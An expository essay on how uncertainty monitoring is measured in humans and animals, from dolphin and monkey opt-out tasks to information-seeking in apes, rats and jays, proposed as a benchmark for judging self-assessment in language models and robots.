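# Uncertainty Monitoring in Humans and Animals as a Benchmark for Machine Self-Assessment

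## What does it mean to know the limits of one's own ability?

Metacognition is the capacity to judge one's own knowledge or performance and to act on that judgment. A student uses it when she decides she has revised enough for an exam, and a climber uses it when he turns back from a wall he doubts he can manage. The psychologist John Flavell introduced the term in the 1970s. *The future of metacognition research* (Katyal and Fleming, 2024) quotes one of his early examples, in which children studied some material until they felt ready to recall it. The older children were usually ready when they said they were, but the younger children usually were not. Poor memory alone does not explain the younger children's mistake, since a child who knew her memory was poor would have kept studying.

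Psychologists have since looked for the same capacity in adults, in patients with brain damage, and in apes, monkeys and rats. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), computer scientists have looked for it in language models, the systems behind chatbots, since about 2023. They have not settled on a definition, and their findings conflict. Most users of such a system want it to have competence awareness, the ability to predict where it will succeed and where it will fail.

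### Doing a task and judging whether one can do it

Suppose a monkey, a person and a robot each face ten trials, some easy and some hard. The monkey sees two boxes of dots and touches the one with more dots. The person answers general-knowledge questions. The robot picks up objects, from a wooden block to a thin wine glass. All three may skip any trial. A success earns a full reward (for the robot, points in a score), a failure earns nothing and wastes time, and a skip earns a small, guaranteed reward. Psychologists call the skip an opt-out response.

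Comparing dots, recalling a capital city and gripping a glass are first-order tasks. Metacognition is thinking about one's own handling of such a task. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, whom Katyal and Fleming quote, imagines someone who judges that the longest of nine lines is the one on the left, but also judges that she may well be wrong. Her doubt is about her own judgment rather than the lines. But I can doubt that a football team will win the league without judging myself at all. Similarly, a robot's estimate that a wine glass is slippery is about the glass, while its estimate that its gripper will drop the glass is about the robot itself.

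Metacognition has two parts, monitoring and control. Monitoring is judging whether one can do the task, as when a person taking a test notices that nothing comes to mind when she reads a question. Control is what she does about it, such as skipping the question or thinking for longer. Either part can fail while the other works. She may notice that she is guessing and answer anyway, because skipping feels like defeat. A robot might have an internal signal that drops before every failed grasp, but its software might not use that signal to decide whether to skip the grasp. An observer who looked only at whether they skipped would wrongly conclude that both lacked monitoring.

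AI researchers often use the word "metacognition" more loosely. Liu and colleagues note that many papers use it for a model's review and revision of its own answers. Revision can increase the number of correct answers, but this does not show whether the model can identify the wrong ones beforehand or afterwards.

### Confidence before and after an attempt

A subject can judge its performance on a trial before attempting it (prospective confidence) or afterward (retrospective confidence). The choice to skip comes before the attempt, so it draws on prospective confidence. If the monkey instead answers and then bets on its answer, the bet draws on retrospective confidence. Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition about the past and future*, cite several lines of evidence that the two do not always vary together, which suggests they rely on different cues or mental resources.

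Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, compared confidence ratings that 26 people made before or after a visual task. Participants looked at six striped patches for a fifth of a second and reported whether one had a higher contrast than the rest. They rated their confidence for either a single trial or a run of five. When they rated a single trial afterwards, their confidence tracked their accuracy well, with a rise of one standard deviation in confidence going with about 80% higher odds of a correct answer. When they rated it beforehand, the same rise went with only about 8% higher odds, which the researchers could not distinguish from no increase.

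Confidence is probably more accurate after answering than before because people then know how clear the patches looked and how quickly the answer came. Otomo and Kawachi's participants had to rate the coming trial before seeing any of it, which is about as hard as prospective judgment can get, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that people lack the ability altogether. *But I Was So Sure!* found that confidence given before solving anagrams was also less accurate, but it still rose and fell with performance. So in the ten trials, it matters a good deal whether the monkey sees the dots before it has to decide about skipping.

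### Why skill and self-judgment differ

Suppose that the monkey gets eight trials out of ten right when it has no option to skip, and that when it does have the option, its skips fall on easy and hard trials alike. Suppose that the robot succeeds on only five, and skips exactly the five on which it would have dropped the object. The monkey is better at its task. The robot's choices carry more information about its own limits, and most people would rather lend it their glassware, provided that somebody else can deal with whatever it skips. (Experimenters find out what would have happened on the skipped trials by withholding the option some of the time.)

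Skill at a task and the ability to judge one's own answers are not fully independent, however. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of a subject who has no skill at a task with two possible answers. Half of the subject's answers will be right by luck, but the subject cannot tell which ones, because nothing inside the subject differs between the right answers and the wrong ones. More generally, the same person will look like a better judge of herself on an easy task than on a hard one. Researchers therefore distinguish between metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a subject's confidence separates correct responses from errors, and metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to skill at the task.

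When an experiment mixes easy and hard trials, a subject can choose sensibly which ones to skip just by responding to how they look, if the hard ones look hard. Katyal and Fleming point out that human participants can also use varying difficulty as a cue, which inflates their self-monitoring scores.

### Why good calibration is not enough

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. Suppose the person rates her confidence at 70% on each of her ten questions and gets seven right. Her calibration is perfect, and she knows roughly how good she is at general knowledge. But her ratings don't help her decide which questions to skip or which answers to distrust, because she gave the three questions she got wrong the same rating as the other seven.

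The opposite is also possible, as an example from Fleming and Lau shows. A subject answers 60% of the questions correctly, giving 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her average confidence is 86%, far above her success rate, so she is poorly calibrated. Yet her ratings separate her right answers from her wrong ones perfectly. Anyone who knew this pattern could rely on the answers she rated 90% and distrust those she rated 80%.

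I think the second kind of subject is in the better position, at least when someone has time to study her record, because a simple translation of her numbers would repair her calibration. Translation can't help the subject who always answers "70%", because those ratings contain no information about individual questions. Both subjects differ from the shy person who gives low confidence to everything. The shy person shows confidence bias, a general tendency to report high or low confidence whatever the trial. This bias reveals little about whether she could tell her successes from her failures if she were less modest.

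Otomo and Kawachi found something like this split. Participants who were more confident on average also tended to be more accurate, even when they gave their ratings beforehand. But as the earlier figures showed, a participant's advance ratings did not reliably predict the trials on which that participant would do well. The average ratings were also poorly calibrated, since participants underestimated themselves in every condition. Participants had a rough idea of how good they were compared with others, which we might mistake for an ability to foresee their own performance if we looked only at the averages.

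### The machines in question

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next fragment, and then adjust so that its replies are useful. The network also computes a probability for every fragment it might have produced. Researchers can use these probabilities as a rough measure of confidence that does not depend on what the reply claims.

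A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", into robot movements. Developers train it largely on recordings of robots performing tasks, often with a person steering them. This training need not require the model to estimate whether an attempt will succeed, so a robot trained this way may have no counterpart to confidence unless its designers add one or one develops as a by-product.

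### Why behaviour counts for more than self-report

Asking people whether they know their limits is a less reliable test than one might hope. Katyal and Fleming call questionnaires about self-knowledge circular, because a person needs self-knowledge to fill one in accurately. For example, when asked "How is your memory compared to what it was one year ago?", someone with a good memory and sound judgment will give a high rating, but so may someone with a bad memory who has failed to notice it.

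Double (2025), in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, tested whether people who say they monitor themselves well actually do. He wrote a questionnaire with statements such as "I know when I am performing well", and compared 179 people's responses with the confidence ratings they gave while comparing boxes of dots and, for 87 of them, while solving reasoning puzzles. People who described themselves as good monitors tended to have confidence ratings that matched their accuracy slightly less well, with correlations of about −0.15 on the dots and −0.23 on the puzzles. They were also more confident about the dots. These effects are small, and the measures that correct for skill and confidence bias, which Double could compute only for the dots, showed no reliable relationship. Either way, the questionnaire did not identify the people who monitor themselves well.

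Double's study also shows that confidence ratings on single trials remain useful self-reports. A researcher does not have to believe these ratings, because she can compare a hundred of them with the outcomes and see whether they are higher when the answers are right. She can therefore treat the ratings as behaviour, much like button presses.

Monkeys cannot fill in questionnaires, so animal researchers have had to rely on behaviour from the start. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes tests in which the animal can avoid a hard problem, look for missing information or gamble on having been right. Rats wait longer for food after some decisions than after others, and *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) cites evidence that this pattern closely matches the confidence that humans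 and monkeys report.

Language models, unlike animals, easily produce descriptions of themselves. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, argues that these descriptions should be set aside for this reason. Models are trained on a vast amount of human writing about doubt, certainty and inner life, and training rewards replies that are plausible and pleasing. A model's fluent account of being unsure could therefore come from its training data and have no connection to its state at that moment. This is why Ackerman borrowed his approach from research on animals.

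*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives two requirements for a self-report to count as introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on the system's internal states, not on the input alone, and it must come from a representation of the system's own processing, such as a representation that the answer was a guess. If a model replies "I'm not certain" to a question about a minor medieval bishop, the reply may be appropriate, but it is not evidence that the model has access to its internal states, because anyone could have predicted it from the obscurity of the question.

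A model's stated confidence still has some value. Steyvers and Peters report that confidence read from a model's output probabilities generally separates right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence the model states in words. But *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped to predict when a model would decline to answer, even when the analysis controlled for the probability-based measure. Only a model's behaviour can show how closely what it states is linked to what it does, and whether that link involves anything like self-monitoring.

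### What a pass would show

In machine learning, a benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Using the animal experiments as a benchmark means giving a machine the same kind of choice the monkey had, with the controls that animal researchers developed to avoid overstating an animal's abilities, and comparing the machine's pattern of choices with those of monkeys and people. Voudouris (2025) argues in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that tests designed for humans can overestimate or underestimate an AI system's abilities, and that animal researchers have faced the same difficulty for decades.

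Copying the procedure exactly would not make the test fair, because a monkey cares about juice, while a language model has no stake in a small certain reward unless the instructions or its training give it one. *Just aware enough* (2026) argues more generally that evaluators should design tasks to suit the system and its environment, and look for an ability across tasks instead of relying on a single result.

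If the robot skips mostly the trials on which it would have failed, it has some information that predicts whether it will succeed, and that information affects what it does. But the pattern of skipping does not show where the information comes from. The robot might skip everything transparent because its designers penalised broken glass in training. Animals might likewise have learned which stimuli tend to go unrewarded, without monitoring themselves at all (the associative account). Subias and colleagues accept that no existing design rules out every associative explanation, and they recommend several different tests on the same species. They also caution that people may use outward cues when they judge themselves, so the use of such cues is not enough to exclude metacognition.

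A pass would not show awareness either. Subias and colleagues discuss the psychologist Josef Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. A monkey can be uncertain, and act differently because of it, without thinking that it is uncertain. Likewise, the robot could make ten well-placed skips without knowing that it is uncertain.

Failure is also ambiguous. A robot that never skips may lack any signal of its own likely errors, or it may have one but have been trained in a way that strongly favours attempting every task. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to look for the signal directly, for instance in the probabilities the network assigns to its possible outputs.

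How much these ambiguities matter depends on what one wants to know. A theory of mind needs to explain why the robot skips objects. Someone who only wants unbroken glasses can accept a robot that skips transparent things, as long as those are the things it would break. The rule fails with a clear plastic cup, which the robot skips but could have lifted easily, and with a thin porcelain cup, which it tries to lift and may break.

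## How can an animal show that it is unsure?

An experimenter can find out whether a monkey is guessing by offering it a choice that a guessing monkey and a knowing monkey would make differently. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) lists what such an experiment needs. The animal must do a first-order task that someone can score, such as classifying a tone or finding hidden food. Its success must vary, since an animal that never fails has no bad trials to avoid. It also needs a second response, such as skipping, that could reflect a judgment about how the task will go. The experimenter must then check that the two responses are correlated, with the animal skipping trials it would have failed. This check is strongest when the experimenter controls what the animal knows, for instance by withholding necessary information on some trials.

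Meeting all of these conditions does not rule out the associative account. Researchers have changed their experiments partly to make that account harder to defend.

### A dolphin with a third paddle

J. David Smith and colleagues (1995) ran the first experiment designed to look for metacognition in an animal, using a single bottlenosed dolphin. The dolphin heard a tone and had to press the left paddle if the pitch was exactly 2,100 hertz, or the right paddle if it was lower, down to 1,200 hertz. By Hampton's account, the dolphin did well with low tones and worse as the pitch approached 2,100, where it tended to press the left paddle for slightly lower tones. The researchers then added a third paddle that replaced the trial with an easy one at 1,200 hertz. The dolphin rarely pressed this paddle after low tones, but pressed it more often as the pitch neared 2,100.

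Skipping delayed any reward, because the dolphin had to go through another trial before it could earn anything. It made sense only when an error was likely, and that was broadly when the dolphin skipped. The weakness of the design is that difficulty varied with pitch throughout, so someone who had studied the dolphin's record could have predicted many of its skips from the pitch alone, without knowing the dolphin's state on a particular trial.

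Smith and colleagues (2019) later recalled hoping that such experiments would help scientists study animal consciousness. For years, however, the response was mostly what they describe as constructive criticism of the experiments themselves.

Smith and colleagues (1997) gave monkeys and people the same visual task. On each trial, a screen showed a box of lit pixels, and the subject had to classify it as sparse or dense. Boxes near the boundary between the two were hard to classify. The subject could also choose an "uncertain" icon, which avoided the risk of an error. Monkeys and people both used this icon mainly for boxes near the boundary. Monkeys can't report that they were in doubt, as people can, so the case for doubt in monkeys rests on how closely their pattern of choices matches that of people.

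In a later version of this task, monkeys and people classified the boxes without any feedback and then chose how much to risk on each answer. Riskier choices brought a larger reward if the answer was right and a longer timeout if it was wrong. With two levels of risk, the monkeys used them sensibly, and one performed almost identically to the people. With three levels, people used them as a graded scale of confidence, but neither monkey did. Monkeys may have a coarser sense of confidence than people, or these two may not have worked out what the middle option was for. The experimenters had told the people what the responses meant, while the monkeys had to learn it from the payoffs.

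### When does skipping pay?

Whether an animal should skip a trial depends on the rewards as well as on its chance of success. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward R, an error earns nothing, and a skip earns a smaller, certain reward r. If the animal's chance of answering correctly is p, taking the trial earns pR on average and skipping earns r, so the animal does better to skip when p is less than r/R.

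For example, suppose a correct answer earns five raisins and a skip earns three, so the threshold is 3/5, or 60%. Suppose also that a monkey faces thirty trials, each with two possible answers. It is right 95% of the time on ten easy trials and 75% of the time on ten medium ones, and it can only guess on the ten hard ones.

- If it takes every trial, it earns 110 raisins on average.
- If it skips only the hard trials, it earns 115.
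- If it skips the medium trials as well, it earns 107.5.
- If it skips ten trials at random, it earns about 103.

The best policy is only about 5% better than never skipping. This may be one reason animals take so long to learn to use the skip option. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* reports that training for the classic opt-out task takes many hundreds of trials.

If the reward for a skip drops to two raisins, the threshold falls to 40%. A monkey that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so it should never skip. It could know that it was guessing and still be right to take every trial, but an experimenter might conclude that it couldn't tell when it was guessing. If the same test had six possible answers, a guess would earn less than one raisin on average, and a monkey that knew it was guessing should skip.

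Animals also have preferences about risk that this arithmetic leaves out. *Nonhuman gamblers* describes an experiment by McCoy and Platt in which rhesus monkeys earned fruit juice by looking at one of two targets. The safe target always gave the same amount, and the risky one gave either more or less, with the same average. The monkeys strongly preferred the risky target, and they still preferred it when the researchers cut the chance of the larger amount from 50% to 30%, which meant the safe target gave more juice on average. A monkey with this preference will take some trials that it should skip, so it will look overconfident even if it judges its chances accurately. Whether an animal skips more often as its chance of success falls is therefore more informative than whether it starts skipping at exactly r/R.

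Capuchins, which are small South American monkeys, can compare a sure reward with an average one. *Do Social Conditions Affect Capuchin Monkeys' (Cebus apella) Choices* (Beran, Perdue and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier test in which capuchins and people chose between two amounts but could see only one. Both species took the visible amount when it was larger than the average they had earned so far in that session, and the hidden one when it was smaller. This makes it more surprising that capuchins seldom skip trials they are likely to fail.

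### Choosing before the test

*Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (Hampton, 2001) tested two male rhesus monkeys and moved the choice to before the test. Each trial began with a picture, which disappeared, and the monkey waited. On two-thirds of the trials, the monkey then chose whether to take a memory test or decline it. On the rest, it had to take the test. The test showed several pictures, and the monkey had to touch the one it had seen. According to Times Higher Education, a correct answer earned the monkey's favourite food, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned a small but certain reward.

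The dolphin had already heard the difficult tone when it chose a paddle, but Hampton's monkeys had to choose whether to take the test before they saw the test pictures. The monkeys therefore could not base the decision on how confusing the pictures looked or on their own hesitation between them.

The forced tests measure how accurate the monkey is when it cannot decline. If it can tell when it has forgotten, it will decline the test on those trials, and will be more accurate on the tests it chooses than on forced tests. This difference is the chosen-forced advantage. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60% of trials and has to guess among four pictures on the other 40%. On forced tests it will score 70%, because a quarter of its guesses will be right. If it declines exactly the trials on which it has forgotten, it will score 100% on the tests it chooses. If it declines just as often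 but at random, it will score 70% on these too. A real monkey will usually score somewhere in between, and its score shows how much its choices depend on whether it remembers.

Both of Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take. He also varied the wait. According to the summary in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a paper on an Arctic fox, the monkeys remembered less and declined more tests after longer waits. But when they could decline, their accuracy on the tests they took remained high even after long waits.

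A monkey could learn to decline the test after long waits by judging how much time had passed, without examining its memory. So Hampton also ran trials with the usual wait and choice but no picture at the start, which left the monkey with nothing to remember. A monkey that consults its memory should decline on these trials, and both monkeys declined more often on them. They may still have reacted to the missing picture simply because it was unusual, but they had not had a long series of these trials from which to learn that declining was the better choice.

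The result came from only two monkeys, but later work supports it. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, found that rhesus monkeys still declined tests sensibly when the researchers changed the conditions in several ways. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025), six male monkeys judged their memory either while waiting for the test or when it appeared. Their judgments were accurate at both times, whether the task favoured holding a picture in mind or recognising it as familiar.

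*Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019) cites evidence that monkeys improve their accuracy more when they choose whether to take a test while they can see it than when they choose beforehand. This is not surprising, because seeing the test gives them information about its difficulty. People also judge a visual task better once they have seen it. So an animal that does poorly when it has to choose in advance may have had less information.

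### Bets and hints

In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (2007), Kornell, Son and Terrace let rhesus monkeys bet on their own answers. A monkey saw six pictures one after another, then nine pictures together, and had to touch the one that had been among the six. Before it learned whether it was right, it chose between two icons. With the high-risk icon, it won three tokens for a correct answer and lost three for a wrong one. With the low-risk icon, it received one token either way. The monkeys could exchange the tokens for food.

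The threshold is different here because the monkey loses tokens for an error. A high-risk bet earns 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3 tokens on average, where p is the probability that the answer is right. This is more than the single safe token only when p is above two-thirds. A monkey that is right half the time breaks even on high-risk bets, and one guessing among nine pictures loses more than two tokens per bet on average. The monkeys chose the high-risk icon more often after correct answers than after errors, even though they had no feedback yet, so their bets contained information about whether they were right.

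These monkeys had learned to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks before they were given the memory task, and the skill carried over. Learning that certain pictures or patterns go with losses would not have helped them, because both the stimuli and the kind of judgment were new. The icons and tokens, however, stayed the same. The transfer shows that the monkeys did not have to relearn what each icon was worth, but it does not show what they based their bets on.

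In another experiment, Kornell and colleagues let the monkeys request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error. A hint showed the monkey what to do next, but a monkey that used one got a less attractive treat. The monkeys asked for hints more often when a problem was new and less often as they learned it. Requesting a hint is a more useful form of control than skipping a question, because it helps the monkey answer. The requests can also be explained more simply, because a monkey early in training has had few rewards for answering unaided and may press whichever button has recently earned it a treat.

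### Looking before choosing

In the wild, an animal that lacks information can often go and get it. Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter used this behavior to design a test that needs hardly any training. An experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in view of the animal and sometimes behind a screen. The animal can bend down and look through the tubes before it chooses one. According to Subias and colleagues' review of primate studies, chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas look more often when they have not seen where the food was hidden.

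The simplest objection is that an ape that does not know where the food is will search until it sees some, then grab it. Several findings count against this. Some apes heard the food rattle when the experimenter shook the right tube, and those that could use the sound then looked less. When looking took more effort, apes cut back mainly when they had already seen the food being hidden, and kept looking when they had not. Sometimes an ape looked into an empty tube and then chose the other one without checking it. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) cites studies in which this happened on 17 to 34% of trials, depending on the species. But apes rarely make this inference when there are more than two tubes, so it is weaker support than the other findings.

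Apes also check occasionally when they have seen where the food is. Call compared this to a traveller who checks several times that she has her passport. The calculation for skipping can be adapted to explain this behaviour. If an ape has a chance p of choosing the right tube without looking, a look raises that chance to nearly 1, so the look is worth about (1 − p)R. Looking is worthwhile when this is more than the effort of bending down. For an ape that is 95% sure, a look is worth a twentieth of the reward, which may be enough if the reward is a favourite food and the look is easy. The same reasoning predicts that apes should look more when the food is better, and Call found that they did. If an ape looked only because nothing drew it strongly to one tube, better food should make it look less when it knew the location, because it would be drawn more strongly to that tube.

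Chimpanzees also seek information when two pieces of evidence conflict. In an experiment reviewed by Subias and colleagues, chimpanzees and children chose the larger of two rewards in boxes with windows. The experimenter then turned the boxes so that lenses in other windows made the rewards look bigger or smaller than before. When the new view contradicted their first choice, the chimpanzees and five-year-old children looked in from the top before making a final choice, but three-year-olds did not.

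Rhesus monkeys also pass such tests, even without practice. Rosati and Santos (2016), in *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, gave each of 120 semi-wild monkeys a single trial, so none could learn from earlier ones. According to Scientific American, the researchers hid food either in one tube or in one of two tubes that formed a V, and half of the monkeys could watch. A monkey that stood where the two tubes met could check both. The monkeys usually went to the right place when they had seen the food go in, and peered into the centre when something had blocked their view.

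Computer tasks can measure how much information an animal seeks, not just whether it looks. *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* (Yuki, Sakurai and Yanagihara, 2023) describes an experiment in which rhesus monkeys had to classify a picture covered by several blocks. Each touch of a button removed one block, and the monkeys pressed it more times when the blocks hid more of the picture. When one block hid all of a small picture, they pressed until that block disappeared. They thus seemed to stop when they had seen enough.

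#### Wild macaques and the price of a look

Subias, Katsu and Yamada ran the tube test in a free-ranging group of about 450 Japanese macaques on the island of Awaji. They began training about thirty monkeys, and ten of them, nine males and one female, stayed long enough to finish. Each monkey sat outside a hut and reached through wire mesh to an apparatus with four tubes. In early trials with only two tubes, the monkeys seldom looked inside, perhaps because a guess was right half the time.

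The experimenter put food in one of four tubes. On obvious trials, she put a finger into that tube only. On ambiguous trials, she passed the food between her hands and then put her fingers into all four tubes, dropping the food in one without the monkey seeing which. She also varied the reward, which was a peanut (the favourite) or a piece of sweet potato or carrot, and how low the apparatus stood, since a lower one took more effort to look into. Because willingness to bend down differed between monkeys and from day to day, she adjusted the height for each monkey at every session. A monkey looked on about 50 to 75% of trials at the easy height and 25 to 50% at the hard height. Each monkey had twelve trials of each of the eight combinations. On further trials, plugs prevented the monkeys from looking, so the researchers could check that the monkeys could remember an obvious location and could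 not work out an ambiguous one.

The macaques looked more often after ambiguous baiting, and both the effort and the food influenced how often they looked. Subias and colleagues' review counts this among the studies in which better food did not reduce looking in the way that simple attraction to the food would predict. The weak point is that the monkeys could see the difference between the two kinds of baiting. An animal might learn to look first whenever a hand makes four visits, but this habit alone would not lead it to weigh the effort against the value of the food.

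### Which species pass, and how convincingly?

Hampton's 2019 article roughly ranks species by the evidence that they monitor their own uncertainty. The evidence is strong for rhesus monkeys and comparatively strong for rats. Brown capuchins are much less likely to pass the tests, and the evidence for pigeons and dogs is relatively weak. Hampton warns that part of the difference may come from how much researchers have studied each species and how well the tests suit it.

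Capuchins rarely use the uncertainty response on the kind of two-choice task that rhesus monkeys do well. But a monkey that tolerates risk has little reason to skip a trial when a guess succeeds half the time. Michael Beran and colleagues therefore gave both species a search task with six stimuli, in which a blind guess is right about one time in six. The capuchins used the response more readily on this task, which narrowed the gap between the species. Yuki and colleagues note that in tube tests, by contrast, capuchins often look even when they have watched the experimenter hide the food or when only one cup could contain it. Crows check on nearly every trial too. Looking may just be a habit that the apparatus triggers. But if looking takes almost no effort, always looking is the best policy, and it gives no evidence about what the animal knows. Subias and colleagues conclude that it remains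 unclear whether capuchins are metacognitive.

Researchers have mostly given great apes related tests that avoid the long training of the classic opt-out task. In one, an ape can try to find food under one of several cups or take a guaranteed but less attractive reward. Researchers can also watch for hesitation, which requires no training. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a study by Suda and Call in which chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans responded quickly to very easy and very hard problems and hesitated over those in between. Allritz, McEwen and Call (2021), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, found that three chimpanzees wavered more often with their hands when touch-screen choices were harder, even though they almost always chose correctly. Wavering shows that something in the chimpanzee registers difficulty, but only a test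 with a second option, such as a guaranteed reward, can show whether the chimpanzee can use that signal to make decisions.

Rats have passed opt-out tests, including one in which they had to choose before they saw the test, but for a long time they failed to seek information. In one experiment a barrier hid a visual cue at the junction of a maze. As the barrier grew taller, the rats' choices became less accurate, and they showed no sign of trying to see past it. Yuki and colleagues suspected that the rats did not find it worth climbing to look when they could choose the right path half the time by guessing, so they designed a task in which looking took little effort. Each of six rats poked its nose into a lit hole. After eight seconds, a hole behind the rat lit up dimly for two seconds, and the rat had to reach it in that time to get water. A rat that did not yet know the timing had to turn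 around and check. In a control task, the rats did not need to look back because the front light went out when the back one came on. The rats looked back about three times as often in the timing task, and their looks became rarer and slower as they learned. They may have checked until they knew the timing, or they may have gradually dropped a movement that no longer gained them anything. The control task makes it unlikely that they looked back merely out of restlessness.

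The results from birds are mixed. Pigeons have not reliably declined the memory tests they were likely to fail. Pigeons, bantams and large-billed crows have shown some ability to judge answers they had already given, but they failed when they had to judge beforehand. Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, tested a member of the crow family that hides food and remembers where. A jay watched an experimenter put its favourite food under one of two red cups and shuffle them, moving them once on easy trials and three or four times on hard ones. It could lift one red cup, or a blue cup that always held its second-favourite food. Seven birds completed 88 trials each, half of them easy. All seven did well on the easy trials they took. The hard trials divided them:

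| Jay | Skipped easy trials | Skipped hard trials | Correct on the hard trials it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolcinea | 7% | 73% | 83% |
| Jaylo | 38% | 75% | 82% |
| Poe | 16% | 71% | 80% |
| Chinook | 7% | 43% | 64% |
| Homer | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| Stuka | 11% | 37% | 34% |
| Godot | 12% | 14% | 40% |

Dolcinea, Jaylo and Poe skipped most of the hard trials and were right on about four-fifths of those they took, as you would expect from birds that take only the trials on which they have followed the food. The other four took most of the hard trials, and their accuracy on them did not differ reliably from guessing. They may still have known they were guessing. A guess between two cups is right half the time, so the blue cup was the better choice only for a bird that valued its second-favourite food more than half as much as its favourite. The researchers established which food each bird preferred,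 but not by how much. Poe was the only jay without a clear preference, so he lost little by skipping, but he still took most of the easy trials.

The samples are small. Dolcinea took only about twelve hard trials and got ten right. Loconsole and colleagues also offered the blue cup on every trial, so there were no forced trials to measure how well the birds would have done without a choice. The three successful jays may have known when they had lost track of the food. They may equally have been better at tracking it and have learned to lift the blue cup after a long shuffle, a cue any onlooker could see. Forced trials would help to separate these possibilities. A jay that skips whenever the shuffle is long, whatever it remembers, should be no more accurate on the long shuffles it chooses to take than on those it has to take.

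## Are the animals judging themselves, or have they learned to avoid hard trials?

Forced trials cannot show whether an animal is judging itself or has learned to avoid a certain kind of impression. The same box of dots may look sparse to a monkey on one trial and middling on the next, and a monkey that avoids middling impressions will skip hard trials and do better on the trials it chooses than on forced ones. Several researchers have built working models of this version of the associative account to test how much of the animals' behaviour it can reproduce.

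### A monkey with three habits

*The comparative study of metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2008) presented an early model of this kind. J. David Smith, who had run the dolphin experiment, nevertheless generally argues that some animals monitor their own uncertainty. As Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) summarise it in *Metacognition in animals*, the model gives each response a strength. A response is strongest at the stimulus for which it earned the animal rewards, and its strength fades exponentially as stimuli become less similar. The opt-out has the same strength for every stimulus because its outcome never changes. In the model, the animal perceives each stimulus with some error and makes whichever response is strongest.

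Suppose a monkey classifies boxes of dots at eight levels of density, where levels 1 to 4 are sparse and levels 5 to 8 are dense. It learned "sparse" from level 1 and "dense" from level 8. The strength of "sparse" is 100 at level 1 and halves with each step, so it is 50 at level 2, 25 at level 3, 12.5 at level 4 and about 6 at level 5. The strength of "dense" halves in the same way going down from level 8. The opt-out has a strength of 20 at every level. The monkey will opt out whenever a box looks like level 4 or 5, because the opt-out is the strongest response there.

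Its perception is imperfect. A box looks like its true level on 40% of trials, one level too sparse or too dense on 20% each, and two levels too sparse or too dense on 10% each. A level 4 box then looks like level 4 or 5 on 60% of trials, and the monkey opts out. On another 30% it looks like level 2 or 3, and the monkey correctly presses "sparse". On the last 10% it looks like level 6, and the monkey wrongly presses "dense". So it is right on 30 of every 40 trials it takes, or 75%. When the experimenter removes the opt-out, the monkey presses "sparse" for anything that looks like level 4 or below, and is right 70% of the time. The same arithmetic gives the other sparse levels, and the dense levels mirror them:

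| True level | Opts out | Correct when forced | Correct when it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| 4 | 60% | 70% | 75% |

If all the levels come up equally often, the monkey is right on 97% of the trials it chooses and 90% of forced trials, which is a chosen-forced advantage. It also opts out more on hard trials, yet it never considers whether it is likely to be wrong. The advantage appears even among boxes of the same density, because the monkey's impression of a box varies from one showing to the next.

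A food reward for opting out makes learned avoidance a more plausible explanation, because the food itself reinforces opting out. Smith, Beran and colleagues therefore thought such rewards could make results misleading, though many studies, including Hampton's, had used them. Jozefowiez and colleagues find this objection puzzling, because an animal that earns nothing by declining should always guess, even if it knows that it doesn't know the answer. But in many of the monkey tasks a wrong answer brings a timeout, so opting out still saves time when it earns no food. Macaques also use this kind of opt-out sensibly.

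### Rats that dislike a gamble

Jozefowiez and colleagues built a model from expected payoffs instead of strengths. In it, the animal learns how much each response earns on average after each kind of impression, and picks the one that earns most. They applied the model to an experiment by Foote and Crystal, in which rats judged whether a signal was shorter or longer than four seconds. A correct answer earned the full reward, an error earned nothing, and opting out earned half.

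At first the model never opted out, because it would do so only when its chance of being right was below one half, and the better of two answers is right at least half the time. The researchers then assumed that rats dislike risk. They set the value of an amount *A* of food to *A* raised to a power *c*, where a *c* below 1 means that doubling the food less than doubles its value. The model now opts out when its probability of being right is below (1/2)^*c*. A *c* of 0.46 best matched the rats, which raises the threshold to about 73%, so the model skips many trials.

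With this change, the model opted out more often on harder signals and was more accurate on trials it chose than on forced trials, which are the two usual criteria for metacognition. However, the model had this accuracy advantage at every signal length, while the rats had it only for the hardest signals.

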